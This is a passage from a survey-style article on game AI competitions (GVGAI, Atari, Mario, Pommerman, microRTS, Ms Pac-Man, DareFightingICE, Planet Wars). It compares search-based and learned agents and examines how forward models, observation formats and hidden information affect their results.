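| Seaquest | 1 and 4 | 100%, 100% | 100%, 100%, 100% |

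The 100 percent in Missile Command comes from a level with more cities than missiles, which the player can't lose. Apart from that level, the agents won almost no games on unseen levels of Missile Command. The game involves no chance, so an agent can win a practice level by memorising one sequence of moves, and that sequence is useless on a different map. Balla and colleagues think that some randomness helps because it forces the agent to react to what it sees, but that too much makes the game hard to learn. In Zelda, where the player must avoid several types of randomly moving monster, agents that practised on levels 1 and 2 won almost no games, even on those two levels.

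Seaquest is the exception, and the choice of practice levels explains much of the difference. Bringing four divers to the surface at once earns 1,000 points, while shooting a fish earns 1. Divers appear five times as often on level 4, so an agent that practises there soon discovers the large reward and then goes after divers on the other levels too. The perfect score comes from only two training runs, because the researchers left out a third that failed to learn. In the contest, entrants didn't choose the public levels, so their results on the secret ones depended partly on the organisers' selection.

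The researchers also found that a higher score didn't always mean more wins. After practising on levels 1 and 2 of Seaquest, a version of the agent that rescales its rewards scored more than the basic agent on three of the five levels, but it won 15 percent of its games overall, while the basic agent won 53 percent. Seaquest gives no points for winning, so the agent had little reason to stay alive once it had found the divers. GVGAI ranks agents by wins first and uses scores only to break ties.

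The learning track ran again in 2019. The winning agent averaged its network's image features over the whole screen, so the same network could play levels of any size. Liu credits Niels Justesen and colleagues with another remedy, which reduces memorisation by generating new levels during training and making them harder as the agent improves. The 2018 rules would have allowed this, since entrants could train as they liked.

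### Atari: search with the emulator and learning from the screen

Researchers have compared the two approaches for much longer on Atari 2600 games. The emulator, a program that imitates the console, can save its state and restore it later, so an agent can use it as an exact forward model. In 2013, Marc Bellemare and colleagues released a research version, the Arcade Learning Environment, and tested both search and learning on it. Search scored far higher on most games.

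In 2014, Xiaoxiao Guo and colleagues at the University of Michigan ran a common form of MCTS on seven of the games and trained a neural network to copy its moves. The network then played from the screen alone. The table shows average scores on four of the games, together with those of three learners from DeepMind:

| Game | Search with the emulator (2014) | Network copying the search (2014) | DQN (2013) | DQN (2015) | MuZero (2020) |
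|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breakout | 406 | 175 | 168 | 401 | 864 |
| Q*bert | 18,850 | 11,574 | 1,952 | 10,596 | 72,276 |
| Seaquest | 3,257 | 2,273 | 1,705 | 5,286 | 999,977 |
| Space Invaders | 2,354 | 672 | 581 | 1,976 | 74,335 |

The 2014 search beat the 2013 learner on all four games, but it ran thousands of simulations for each move and was far too slow to play in real time. The network trained to copy the search was fast enough. It was much weaker than the search but still beat the 2013 learner on these games. The 2018 GVGAI rules would have allowed the same method.

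By 2015, DQN had overtaken the 2014 search in Seaquest and nearly caught up in Breakout. It had trained for 200 million frames per game, about 38 days of continuous play, up from 10 million for the 2013 version. By 2020, learned agents were far ahead on all four games. MuZero also searches before each move, but it uses a model of the game that it learned itself.

The agents played under somewhat different test conditions, so small gaps between columns mean little. The early emulator also had no randomness, so simulations predicted the game exactly. Marlos Machado and colleagues recommended in 2018 that the emulator repeat the previous action a quarter of the time, whatever the agent chooses, so that an agent can't win by replaying a memorised sequence.

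Some researchers used the emulator only for exploration. Go-Explore, by Adrien Ecoffet and colleagues at Uber, saves promising states, returns to them and explores from there. It then trains a network to reproduce the best routes despite random disturbances. In Montezuma's Revenge, where the 2015 DQN scored 0, the trained network averaged more than 40,000 points without the emulator's help during play. Earlier learners therefore struggled largely because they had trouble finding the first rewards, which is much easier for an agent that can return to saved states.

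Learned agents now play Atari games better than people by the usual measure, the scores of a professional games tester. DeepMind's Agent57 beat this human baseline on all 57 games in 2020, after almost 80 billion frames of training. By 2022 another DeepMind agent had done the same with 390 million frames, or about 75 days of play. EfficientZero (2021) beat the baseline on the median game of a 26-game set after two hours of play on each. These agents train on the same games they are tested on, so their results don't contradict the GVGAI findings about unseen levels.

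### Mario and Pommerman: entrants who wrote their own simulators

The 2009 Mario AI Competition, organised by Julian Togelius and Sergey Karakovskiy, used an open-source clone of Super Mario Bros. Agents received a grid of the squares around Mario and had about 40 milliseconds to choose which buttons to press. The contest supplied no forward model, but anyone could read the game's code. Robin Baumgarten copied the physics into his agent and planned Mario's route with A*, a standard path-finding method.

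A* always continues from the position with the lowest sum of time already spent and estimated time remaining. Baumgarten's estimate was the time Mario would take to reach the right edge of the screen at full speed if nothing were in the way. Suppose one position took 1.0 second to reach and has an estimated 2.0 seconds remaining, while another took 1.2 seconds, including a jump over a pipe, and has an estimated 1.5 remaining. The sums are 3.0 and 2.7, so the search continues from the second. The agent also penalized routes on which its simulator predicted that Mario would get hurt.

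Three entrants used A* in the main round, which had 40 levels. Baumgarten and Peter Lawford cleared all 40, and Andy Sloane cleared 38. The best agent without A*, a set of hand-written rules, cleared 11, and the agents based on neural networks or evolved programs did worse. All the agents played the same game under the same time limit, which makes this one of the cleaner comparisons. But the entrants chose their own methods, and anyone able to copy the game's physics accurately was probably a strong programmer, so the gap may partly reflect programming skill.

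In 2010 the organisers added levels with dead ends, where an agent that only heads right gets stuck. The simulator was as useful as before, but an agent now also needed a sensible goal. That year's winner, REALM, by Slawomir Bojarski and Clare Bates Congdon, evolved rules for choosing where Mario should go and still used A* in a simulator to get him there.

Pommerman is a version of Bomberman in which teams of two place bombs in a small maze. Twenty-five teams entered the contest at the NeurIPS conference in 2018. Their agents had 100 milliseconds per move and could see only nearby squares. The game's code was open source, so entrants could read the rules and write their own simulators. Takayuki Osogami and Toshihiro Takahashi of IBM Research in Tokyo took first and third place with agents that searched ahead. The best learned agent, Navocado, came fourth.

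A bomb explodes ten steps after a player places it, so an agent needs to look about that far ahead. With four players and six actions each, there are 1,296 joint moves per step and about 10³¹ possible sequences of ten steps. The IBM agents searched all the branches for only a few steps and then followed a single pessimistic scenario, in which each enemy could be in several places at once. They preferred moves that left them many safe squares in that scenario. The delay also caused trouble for learning agents. An agent that places bombs at random usually kills itself, so it soon learns to avoid bombs and then can't beat anyone. Skynet, a learned agent from the research lab Borealis AI that finished just behind Navocado, relied on a hand-written filter to block moves that led to certain death. The filter looks ahead in a very limited way, so even Skynet depended on some simulation.

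### MicroRTS: scripts and search

In microRTS, the small war game described earlier, the organisers supply a forward model to every entrant. The comparison is therefore between programs that use the model to search during the match and those that rely on scripts or trained networks and never call it.

*The First MicroRTS Artificial Intelligence Competition* (Ontañón, Barriga and colleagues, 2018) reports on the 2017 contest, which had three entries and five existing bots. In the standard track, StrategyTactics won 68.2 percent of its games across all eight maps. It runs two searches. PuppetSearch plans for the whole army and considers only the decisions that scripts leave open, such as which type of unit to build. When enemies are close, the bot spends 80 percent of its time on NaïveMCTS, a tree search that finds moves for the units in combat.

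POLightRush, a scripted bot, came second with a 67.2 percent win rate. It sends one worker to gather resources, builds a barracks, and then trains light soldiers and sends them straight at the enemy. Each bot played 560 games, so the standard error on its win rate is about 2 points and POLightRush was effectively level with the winner. Ontañón and colleagues report more than 10²² possible joint moves in a single position on a 16-by-16 map, so even with a perfect simulator, a search can look at only a tiny fraction of them in 100 milliseconds.

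The simulator helped most in unusual situations. The scripts did very well on the four maps that entrants knew in advance, which had ordinary starting positions. The four hidden maps had strange starting positions, and there the search bots could work out what to do while the scripts followed plans that no longer suited the game. Pure tree search got weaker as maps got bigger, probably because it couldn't search far enough ahead to reach the point where the armies met.

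A third entry, SCV, used machine learning to choose among 385 strategies, which it built by letting up to four of ten basic scripts vote on each unit's action. It did extremely well on the two largest known maps, which it had trained for, but struggled on the unfamiliar ones. GVGAI's learning agents later also struggled on unseen levels.

The 2017 contest also had a partially observable track, where each player saw only the area around its own units. Its only new entry, BS3NaïveMCTS, remembers where it last saw each enemy, infers some of what it hasn't seen, such as a barracks when it has seen soldiers, and runs a tree search on the resulting guess. It won 61.7 percent and clearly beat ordinary NaïveMCTS, but POLightRush won 67.0 percent. On the largest map, every game ended in a draw because the bots couldn't find each other. Fog of war was off in the 2023 contest, and the MicroRTS competition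 (2024) had a single, fully observable track, so neither tested how learned agents would cope with hidden information.

### RAISocketAI, the first learned winner

Scripted agents won most of the first five contests, including those of 2020 (CoacAI) and 2021 (Mayari). In 2023 RAISocketAI became the first deep reinforcement learning agent to win. *A Competition Winning Deep Reinforcement Learning Agent in microRTS* (Goodfriend, 2024) describes how it was built.

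RAISocketAI has seven neural networks and picks one according to the map. Each network takes the whole board as a grid and chooses an action for every unit at once, without looking ahead. Before each choice, the program removes impossible actions, such as moving into an occupied square. In earlier work by Shengyi Huang and colleagues on a single map, a learner with this filter won 82 percent of its games against scripted bots, and one without it won none.

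Goodfriend trained the networks with PPO (proximal policy optimization), an actor-critic method that limits how far the policy can change in one update. Training at first rewarded useful acts such as gathering resources and building soldiers, and later rewarded almost only winning.

1. The first network played 300 million steps against itself and its own earlier versions. It then beat a set of standard bots in 91 percent of games, but beat CoacAI in only 20 percent.
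2. Goodfriend continued its training in three rounds, with half of the games against CoacAI or Mayari. Afterwards it won about 90 percent of its games against each.
3. He made copies of this network and trained each one on a single map that was unusual or larger than the others. On a 32-by-32 map, the win rate rose from below 10 percent to over 90.
4. For the largest maps he trained smaller networks, because the main one would have taken more than 100 milliseconds per move. They won only 40 percent and never beat CoacAI or Mayari.

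Training RAISocketAI took 70 days of computing on a graphics processor and about 1.5 billion steps, or almost five years of play at ten moves a second. Goodfriend could do this much training because microRTS runs so fast. RAISocketAI never calls a simulator during a match, but its training depended heavily on a fast copy of the game. StarCraft II takes much more computing to simulate, and AlphaStar took far more to train.

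The table shows RAISocketAI's win rates on the eight public maps, first in Goodfriend's own tests against four strong or standard bots and then in the 2023 contest against all opponents:

| Map size | Own tests | 2023 contest |
|---|---|---|
| 8 by 8 (two maps) | 99%, 100% | 66%, 95% |
| 9 by 8 | 98% | 84% |
| 16 by 16 (two maps) | 97%, 97% | 100%, 75% |
| 24 by 24 | 98% | 80% |
| 32 by 32 | 94% | 54% |
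| 64 by 64 | 25% | 34% |

RAISocketAI won 72 percent of its contest games, the best of the 11 submissions. Two baseline bots did better, but baselines can't win the contest. Mayari won 82 percent of its games, and 2L, a set of automatically generated scripts, won 76 percent. RAISocketAI won 65 percent of its games against Mayari and 60 percent against 2L, so it must have done worse than they did against other opponents. It finished 6 percentage points ahead of the runner-up, the scripted ObiBotKenobi, but won only 51 percent of their direct games.

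Goodfriend suspects that RAISocketAI lost many games because the contest machines were slow. The organisers ran each map in several batches. On the first 8-by-8 map, the bot won nearly every game in three batches and lost nearly every game in the other two. The opponents were the same in every batch, so they can't explain the difference. When the bot misses the 100-millisecond limit it skips its move, so a bot that wins on a fast computer can stand still on a slow one. The contest machines also had no graphics processor, which puts large networks at a further disadvantage.

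On the largest map, RAISocketAI won no games against Mayari, 2L or POLightRush. Games there last about 3,500 steps, nearly four times as long as on the next largest map, so a learner must connect a win to decisions made thousands of steps earlier. Rushing the enemy works on the other maps, but on this one it seems better to build up an army first, and training rarely produced that strategy.

After the contest, Goodfriend tried starting from imitation, as DeepMind had with AlphaStar. He trained networks to copy Mayari's moves in games against itself and two other scripted bots, and the networks won 71 percent of their games in his own tests. Further training with PPO raised this to 88 percent, matching RAISocketAI. On the largest map, however, the extra training cut their win rate against Mayari from 40 percent to 5 percent. The two stages took 72 days of computing, so the method saved no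 computing time, but it needed no map-specific networks or hand-made rewards.

### MicroRTS since 2023

The highest-ranked submission in 2024 was again a scripted bot, TMA by Alessandro Mazza. It does no search and uses two simple tests on the game state to choose between four scripts: worker rush, worker defence, soldier rush and soldier defence. Mayari and CoacAI, which the organisers entered as baselines, placed above it in one of the two rankings.

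Learned agents can beat TMA, so its win doesn't mean that scripts had overtaken learning. In *Constrained Command-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning with Bandit Strategy Selection in Real-Time Strategy Games*, Leenders, Lindelauf and colleagues (2026) tested two new learned agents against 12 bots on one 16-by-16 map. One was an ordinary PPO policy. The other had learned to carry out commands, such as "build heavy soldiers", that a separate program chose during the game. The PPO policy won all 100 games against TMA but only 1 percent against RAISocketAI. The command-following agent won 95 percent against TMA and 34 percent against RAISocketAI.

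Both agents trained against TMA but not against RAISocketAI, so part of the difference comes from practice. The researchers also trained each agent only once. Still, RAISocketAI was the strongest opponent in their tests three years after its win. But it had trained on the map they used, and they didn't test it on the large maps where it fails.

The scripts have improved as well, because programs now write them. *InnateCoder* (2025), by Rubens Moraes and colleagues, presents a system that starts from short programs written by a language model and searches for better combinations of them. On a 16-by-16 map, the resulting programs won more than 70 percent of their matches against a PPO agent trained for the same number of steps, 300 million. The PPO agent needed about three days with a graphics processor, while InnateCoder needed less than 36 hours on a single ordinary processor. Huang's team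 designed the PPO agent, which is simpler than the 2023 champion, RAISocketAI, so the result doesn't show whether InnateCoder would beat RAISocketAI.

The 2025 rules may make the contest easier for learning agents. The microRTS AI competition lists ten public maps, all 16 by 16, whereas the 2023 public maps ranged from 8 by 8 to 64 by 64. This removes the long games in which RAISocketAI did worst, and a network for a 16-by-16 map can be small enough to choose its actions in time. Entrants can train on these maps for as long as they like, so a win under the 2025 rules would be weaker evidence that an agent can handle maps of other sizes.

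## The same games with different observations

Contest organisers have also changed what agents see while keeping the game roughly the same. Sometimes only the form changes, and the agent gets a picture or a soundtrack instead of a list of objects. Other times the organisers hide some of the information, as fog of war does in StarCraft.

### Perception and hidden information

At one pixel per unit, a screenshot of the GVGAI board in Liu's example would have 46,000 pixels with three colour values each, or 138,000 unlabelled numbers. An agent that works from the screenshot has to learn which pixels belong together, which patches are the same kind of thing, and when a patch has moved. An agent with the object list can skip this and start learning, for example, what happens when it touches an object of type 11. A planner with a forward model needs even less perception, because the simulator already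 contains every object.

Hidden information causes a different problem for plain tree search, which starts every simulation from a copy of the current state. An agent that sees only part of the state can't make a complete copy. Organisers can't simply give it a copy of the real game, because it could then discover the hidden information by simulating. *AI and Wargaming* (2020) classes chess, Go, Atari and GVGAI as games that show the players everything (GVGAI's hidden portals are a small exception), and StarCraft II as one that doesn't.

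When part of the game state is hidden, the agent usually fills it in at random, in a way that fits what it has seen, and simulates from the resulting state. It repeats this with new guesses and averages the results.

Suppose an army can attack one of two enemy bases, and the enemy's soldiers are equally likely to be at either. Attacking the empty base is worth 100, attacking the defended one is worth 0, and staying at home is worth 60. Over many guesses about where the soldiers are, each attack averages 50, so the agent correctly stays at home. Now suppose the army must first march to a fork in the road and choose a base there. If the agent runs a separate search for each guess, every search treats the soldiers' location as known and picks the empty base at the fork. Marching out then averages 100, so the army sets off, but it reaches the fork with no new information about where the soldiers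 are. Researchers call this error strategy fusion.

Information set MCTS, which Peter Cowling, Edward Powley and Daniel Whitehouse published in 2012, uses a single tree whose nodes represent what the player has seen. Each simulation starts from a new guess about the hidden state, but all the guesses share statistics at the fork, so each base averages 50 there and the agent stays at home. The tree can also give scouting a value, because the scout's report leads to a different node for each base. Scouting gains nothing in separate searches, because each one assumes its guess is correct.

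A program must also update its guesses about the hidden state after each observation. POMCP, by David Silver and Joel Veness (2010), keeps a collection of possible states. After each real move, it simulates the move from these states and keeps the results that match the new observation. Silver and Veness tested it on pocman, a version of Pac-Man with about 10⁵⁶ possible states. *Ms. Pac-Man Versus Ghost Team CIG 2016 Competition* (Williams, Perez-Liebana and Lucas, 2016) describes the ten yes-or-no signals that the pocman player receives at each step. For each of the four directions, one signal shows whether a ghost is in sight and another whether a wall is next to the player. The other two show whether a ghost can be heard within two squares and whether food can be smelled close by.

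The planner must search these guesses within the same time budget. If a GVGAI planner with 480 simulator calls searched ten guesses separately, it would have 48 calls for each, enough for fewer than five ten-step playthroughs.

Averaging over guesses also doesn't tell the agent how to hide its own information or avoid being predictable. Gardner, Perrotta and colleagues (2022) write in *The Machine Reconnaissance Blind Chess Tournament of NeurIPS 2022* that no practical algorithm with sound guarantees was known for reconnaissance blind chess, in which players see only the small regions they choose to inspect. Practical play has advanced since then. In 2025 Obscuro, a program by Brian Zhang and Tuomas Sandholm, beat the top-ranked human at fog-of-war chess, a related game.

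### Ms Pac-Man from the screen

In Ms Pac-Man, the player's character eats pills in a maze while four ghosts chase her. Four power pills let her eat the ghosts for a short time and score 200, 400, 800 and 1,600 points. The University of Essex organised three contests on the game, each with a different observation.

The first used the original game and ran from 2007 to 2011. Agents had to capture the screen and find the ghosts, pills and walls in it. Rohlfshagen, Liu and colleagues (2017), in *Pac-Man Conquers Academia*, give the entries, winners and scores:

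| Edition | Working entries | Winner | Method | Highest score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CEC 2007 | 3 of 5 | Organisers' sample agent | Sample code | 3,810 |
| WCCI 2008 | 11 of 12 | Fitzgerald and colleagues | Rules | 15,970 |
| CEC 2009 | 4 of 5 | ICE Pambush 2 | Rules | 13,059 |
| CIG 2009 | 3 of 4 | ICE Pambush 3 | Rules and path-finding | 30,010 |
| CIG 2010 | 7 of 8 | Martin and colleagues | Simulated ants that search for paths | 21,250 |
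| CIG 2011 | 5 of 5 | Nozomu | MCTS | 36,280 |

The agent with the highest single score won, usually out of 13 runs. This rule favors agents whose scores vary widely. ICE Pambush 3 reportedly averaged about 16,000, roughly half its winning score.

Reading the game from the screen was a large part of the work. In *Automatic Controller of Ms. Pac-Man and Its Performance*, Thawonmas and Matsumoto (2009) report that ICE Pambush 2 scored over 8,000 points more than its predecessor because of better image processing and better decisions, though they changed both at once. The new controller's main tactic was to lure the ghosts towards a power pill and then eat them.

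Search took longer to win because the contest supplied no simulator. Robles and Lucas wrote their own in 2009 and searched every path through the maze to a fixed depth, but their simulator didn't quite match the real game, and Williams and colleagues note that this could lead to errors of judgement. Nozomu was the first MCTS agent to win. Nozomu's designers aimed to avoid pincer moves, in which the ghosts block every escape route, according to *Enhancements for Monte-Carlo Tree Search in Ms Pac-Man*.

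Foderaro and colleagues later reached a high score of 65,200 and an average of 38,172 by modeling how the ghosts decide where to go. The human record was 921,360. In 2017 researchers at Maluuba, a Microsoft company, reached the maximum possible score of 999,990 on the Atari 2600 version with a learner that used maps of the objects' positions instead of the raw picture.

### Ms Pac-Man with game objects, then with a limited view

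The second contest ran four times in 2011 and 2012 on a Java version of the game. Agents had 40 milliseconds per move and could query the game for the position of everything in it, copy the game and simulate ahead. Entrants could now write agents for the ghosts as well. At the CIG conference in 2011, the screen-capture contest had 5 entries and the new one had 22 competitors. The new contest had 84 competitors from 25 countries at WCCI 2012. Many people evidently wanted to write game-playing agents without having to write the image processing.

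MCTS did well on both sides. *Applying Monte-Carlo Tree Search to Collaboratively Controlling of a Ghost Team* (Nguyen and Thawonmas, 2011) describes the team that won the ghost side at CEC 2011, which used MCTS for three ghosts and rules for the fourth. The player from Maastricht University's *Ms. Pac-Man* project came second at WCCI 2012 and won at CIG 2012. Tom Pepels, Mark Winands and Marc Lanctot built it on MCTS with a variable-depth tree, long-term goals and non-random rollouts for both sides, and reused the tree between moves. Scores in these contests depended on how good the other entrants' ghosts were, so they can't be compared with scores from the screen-capture contests.

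In the third contest, first held in 2016, Ms Pac-Man and the ghosts could see along straight corridors in every direction but not around corners. The ghosts could send each other short messages, such as where they had seen her, but the messages arrived after a delay.

Williams and colleagues measured the effect before the contest opened. Their simple player runs from nearby ghosts, chases edible ones and otherwise heads for the nearest pill. Their simple ghosts chase her 90 percent of the time unless she can eat them or is close to a power pill. The researchers limited the view of one side or both and ran 1,000 games for each combination. These are Ms Pac-Man's average scores:

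| | Ghosts see everything | Ghosts see along corridors | Ghosts see along corridors and send messages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ms Pac-Man sees everything | 3,896 | 17,257 | 5,769 |
| Ms Pac-Man sees along corridors | 1,754 | 2,708 | 2,349 |

The limited view lowered the player's score by 55 percent against ghosts that saw everything, and by 84 percent against ghosts that had the same limited view and no messages. How much hidden information hurts a player therefore depends heavily on what the opponent can see. Messages made up for about 86 percent of what the ghosts had lost against the player who saw everything, but only about 38 percent against the player with the limited view.

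The agents in this test kept their strategies, which coped poorly with missing information. The player with limited observations moved at random when she saw nothing useful. An agent that remembered uneaten pills or guessed where the ghosts had gone would presumably have lost less.

The contest results also suggest that better programs could score much higher even with a limited view. GiangCao won in 2016 with an average of 6,349 points, and dalhousie came second with 5,879. The organisers' rule-based starter agent averaged 2,448, and random moves averaged 1,630.

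### Fighting games, from data to sound

The Intelligent Computer Entertainment Lab at Ritsumeikan University in Japan ran the Fighting Game AI Competition from 2013 to 2021. Two characters fight on a flat stage with punches, kicks and projectiles. The game runs at 60 frames per second, so an agent has under 17 milliseconds per frame. Agents received exact data on both fighters, including their positions, health and current moves, but with a delay of 15 frames (a quarter of a second) to simulate human reaction time.

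The contest also supplied a simulator, which made the delay manageable. The organisers' sample MCTS agent first simulated the missing quarter of a second, then ran its tree search from the estimated current state. The estimate could be wrong if the opponent had started a new move during that time, but most of the state was still right.

Eita Aoki's agents won every year from 2016 to 2019. His 2018 winner, Thunder, combined MCTS with rules. His 2019 winner instead used rules for each character and minimax search, which assumes the opponent's best reply. The 2020 winner, ERHEA_PI, used rolling horizon evolution with a learned model of the opponent. In 2021, two agents from the games company NetEase came first and second and Aoki's came third, according to Intelligent Computer Entertainment Lab's *Fighting Game AI Competition* (2021). *A Deep Reinforcement Learning Blind AI in DareFightingICE*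 (2022) cites follow-up work by the 2020 winners, who trained an agent with the reinforcement learning algorithm PPO and picked strong earlier agents more often as training opponents.

In 2022 the organisers stopped giving agents the data, and agents in the renamed DareFightingICE contest play by sound alone. *Enhanced DareFightingICE Competitions* (Khan, Nimpattanavong et al., 2024) lists three forms in which an agent can receive the sound: the raw sound wave, its Fourier transform, which gives the strength of each pitch, and a mel spectrogram, which shows how the pitches change over time on a scale close to human hearing. The game has 51 sound effects, which come from the direction of the fighters. A heartbeat on the left means that player 1's health is below 50 out of 400, and one on the right means the same for player 2. Another sound plays when a fighter touches the edge of the stage.

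The old simulator was of little use without a state to start from. Aoki's 2022 entry, Sounder, made little attempt to work out the state. According to his outline, reproduced in *DareFightingICE Competition* (Thawonmas, Dai and colleagues, 2022), the agent slides if it can and otherwise does a crouching kick. Since it can't tell left from right, it tries the command for both directions. The organisers' own sample agent was a neural network trained on sound with PPO.

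In 2023 Aoki's PyThunder scored the maximum of 50 points, and a team from the Chinese Academy of Sciences came second with 36. *The 2nd DareFightingICE Competition* (Nimpattanavong, Khan and colleagues, 2023) also includes scores for the organisers' two baselines. One, a trained sound agent, got 16 points, behind two entries called RandMan and RandomKun, whose names suggest random play. The other, an MCTS agent that received the full game data, came last of eight with 12.

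The organisers had weakened that MCTS agent by limiting it to 23 iterations per frame, so its last place doesn't mean that hearing beats seeing, but the result does show that an agent can fight competently on sound alone. Intelligent Computer Entertainment Lab's *DareFightingICE Competition (formerly called Fighting Game AI Competition during 2013-2021)* (2025) lists PyThunder as the winner again in 2025, with the trained baseline third and the MCTS baseline joint fourth. There were only three outside entries, so those placings are weak evidence of whether the baselines had caught up.

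The organisers also had three judges play with and without sight to assess how useful different sound designs were. By their older measure, based on remaining health, the judges kept between 67 and 95 percent of their performance when playing blind, depending on the design. Khan and colleagues then added the share of rounds won to the measure, which put five of the six designs between 26 and 73 percent. The sixth scored 159 percent because one judge did three times as well blind, which they treat as an anomaly. Because there were only three judges and the results depend so much on the formula, the figures give only a rough idea of how much sight helps.

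The organisers changed the contest again for 2026. IEEE CoG's *Competitions* announces a DareFightingICE contest for agents that run on language models of up to 7 billion parameters. Entrants may fine-tune the models or steer them with prompts. The agents that play by sound now serve as testers in the separate contest for sound designers.

### Planet Wars with and without ship counts

Planet Wars ran a full-observation league and a partial-observation league at the GECCO conference in July 2025. A team from the Frankfurt University of Applied Sciences won both, with a different agent in each. In the full-observation league, its agent won 99.0 percent of 1,200 games, and the next best of 11 agents won 62.7 percent. In the partial-observation league, its agent won 74.7 percent of 300 games, ahead of a greedy agent with 53.3 percent and a rolling horizon agent with 44.3 percent.

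Rasool, Lakho and Abbas (2025), in *Planet Wars RTS*, explain how the winning agent chooses a move.

1. It lists possible attacks, each from one of its own planets to a target.
2. It rates them by rules of thumb. The target's growth has a weight of 3, distance 2, the threat from the enemy 1.5 and efficiency 1.
3. It simulates 25 to 100 game steps ahead in the forward model, assuming that the opponent does nothing.
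4. It values the final position as its lead in ships plus ten times its lead in growth, and plays the best attack found so far when its time runs out.

The growth term is worth ten more steps of production after the simulation ends. Suppose an attack uses up 12 ships, takes 20 steps to arrive and captures a planet that makes half a ship per step. In a 50-step simulation, the planet makes 15 ships and its growth adds 5 points, so the attack scores 8 points better than waiting. In a 25-step simulation, the planet makes only 2.5 ships, so the attack scores 4.5 points worse. The team found that looking 50 to 75 steps ahead worked best, because shorter simulations missed opportunities and longer ones took too much time.

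For the partial league the team kept this planner and added a component that reconstructs the hidden state. The agent estimates the enemy's ships cautiously, plans less boldly when it knows less, and uses some attacks to scout. It plans from a single reconstruction instead of sampling many possible states, and Rasool and colleagues list planning over several hypotheses as future work. POAdaptive won the hidden-information track of microRTS in 2018. According to *Constrained optimization under uncertainty for decision-making problems* (2019), it too infers the enemy's army from partial observations, and it trains units to counter that army.

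In the team's own tests, its first partial agent won 20.0 percent of its games and the one with reconstruction won 99.8 percent. Most opponents in those tests moved at random, so the first agent's low win rate suggests that it had other faults too.

The fall from 99.0 to 74.7 percent between the two leagues is also hard to attribute to hidden ships, because the partial league had only four agents and one fixed set of game settings, while the full league varied the settings. Still, a careful random agent won 27.7 percent of its games in the partial league and only 12.2 percent in the full one. This would be expected if hidden information made the better agents make more mistakes, although the random agent also faced different opponents.

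Later editions don't help with this question, because planet-wars-rts restricted the 2025 IEEE CoG contest to full observation. The same Frankfurt agent won again, out of 33 submissions, and GalacticArmada came third. *LLaMEA-Agent* (van Stein, 2025) describes how a language model wrote a population of agents in Python, a tournament picked the best, and the model revised those until the budget ran out. In June 2026 Lucas wrote that human ingenuity and reinforcement learning had produced the best Planet Wars agents so far, ahead of such systems. But at GECCO 2025, a neural network trained with PPO won 0.3 percent of its games and came last.

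### Objects or pixels for learners in GVGAI

An object list should help a learner, but a neural network normally expects an input of fixed size, and the number of aliens and bombs keeps changing. For GVGAI games, William Woof and Ke Chen (2018) turned each object into a vector and combined the vectors into one of fixed length, which they fed to a deep reinforcement learner. Their agent did about as well as the existing methods they compared it with. One might expect it to do better if finding the objects were the main difficulty for learners. Kunanusont, Lucas and Perez-Liebana (2017) had already shown that a version of deep Q-learning could learn several GVGAI games from the screen alone.

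The object list is probably more valuable to an agent that learns rules. A rule about touching an object of type 11 applies on any level, whereas an agent given pixels would have to learn to recognise the object before it could learn the rule. Alexander Dockhorn and Daan Apeldoorn (2018) had an agent play at random, record what happened and extract rules about the game's mechanics. The agent then used these rules as an approximate forward model for tree search on levels it hadn't seen. It beat earlier learning agents by a large margin, though its predictions were still limited.

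Chang Ye, Ahmed Khalifa and colleagues (2020) kept the learning method the same and changed only what the agent saw. They centred the picture on the player, rotated it to match the direction the player faced, and cropped it to the nearby squares. Agents trained this way did better on unseen levels, even though they saw less of the board. A network that sees the whole map can memorise a route through it, as Balla and colleagues suspected of their agents, and a cropped view makes that harder.

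### When the entrants change too

The winning score in Ms Pac-Man fell from 36,280 in 2011 to 6,349 in 2016, but very little of that drop can be attributed to hidden ghosts. The 2011 score is the best of about 13 runs of the original game, while the 2016 score is an average in a rewritten game against ghosts that other entrants had programmed. Most comparisons between editions have the same problem, because the organisers rarely change only the observation, and the entrants change as well.

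One exception is Eita Aoki, who won the fighting contest in 2018 using exact data and a simulator, and in 2023 and 2025 using sound. The change in observations forced him to rewrite his agent. Since he won both ways, the contest at least partly measures how good an entrant is at building fighting-game agents, under either set of rules.

Results across editions are better evidence of what is possible than of how much an observation matters. PyThunder's wins show that an agent using only sound can outrank a weakened planner that has full data. To measure how much performance an agent loses by relying on sound, someone would have to run comparable agents with and without the full data, as Williams and colleagues did for the view in Ms Pac-Man.

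*A Fast Evolutionary adaptation for MCTS in Pommerman* (2021) reports a similar test on planning agents, varying how far they could see from 0 to 4 squares and running 50 games per setting. The paper's agent improved as the view widened, and in team games it overtook rolling horizon evolution only at a range of 4. With 50 games, the standard error is up to 7 percentage points, so the crossing point is uncertain. But a team contest that set the range at 2 would probably have ranked rolling horizon evolution above the paper's agent.

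## Controlled experiments on planning agents

The Pommerman test changed only how far the agents could see. Researchers have run similar experiments on GVGAI's planners, varying the thinking time, the reliability of the simulator, the rewards and individual parts of the search. Unlike the contest rankings alone, these results help explain why GVGAI's rules favoured some methods.

### More time per move

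GVGAI agents get 40 milliseconds per move, and the Java engine spends much of that time on inefficient bookkeeping. A ten times faster engine would let planners run ten times as many simulations under the same rules, and the games might turn out to be easy. Nelson tested this in *Investigating Vanilla MCTS Scaling on the GVG-AI Game Corpus* by running the sample MCTS agent on all 62 games public in April 2016. He limited the number of simulations per move instead of the time, so the results wouldn't depend on the computer, and doubled the limit repeatedly from 1 to 1,024. On his machines, 40 milliseconds allowed about 30 simulations.

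At that budget, the agent won around 22 percent of its games. Its win rate levelled off at 26 percent at about 256 simulations and was no higher at 1,024. The agent did get much better at staying alive. With 1,024 simulations, it lost only 22 percent of its games before the experiment's time limit of 1,000 steps. In the remaining 52 percent, time ran out before it had won, which most GVGAI games count as a loss.

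An agent can avoid a truck or a bomb by looking one or two moves ahead, and a few dozen random simulations will usually include the collision. Winning often takes a long series of moves, such as fetching a key and carrying it to a door. The sample agent simulates only ten moves ahead, so it can't find a key eleven squares away however many simulations it runs.

Even a key ten squares away in a straight line is almost impossible to find. With five actions, the first four levels of the tree have 780 nodes, so 1,024 simulations are barely enough to fill them. A simulation that starts from the right node on the fourth level must move in the right direction six times in a row, which happens by chance once in 15,625 attempts on average.

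In *How difficult is the GVG-AI competition?*, Nelson mentions a second possible cause of the plateau. The sample agent stores game states in its tree and so handles chance badly. He varied only the number of simulations, so his experiment can't show whether this or the ten-move limit caused the plateau. The ten-move limit is the likelier cause, because in Geffner and Geffner's comparison the sample agents with and without stored states won almost the same number of games.

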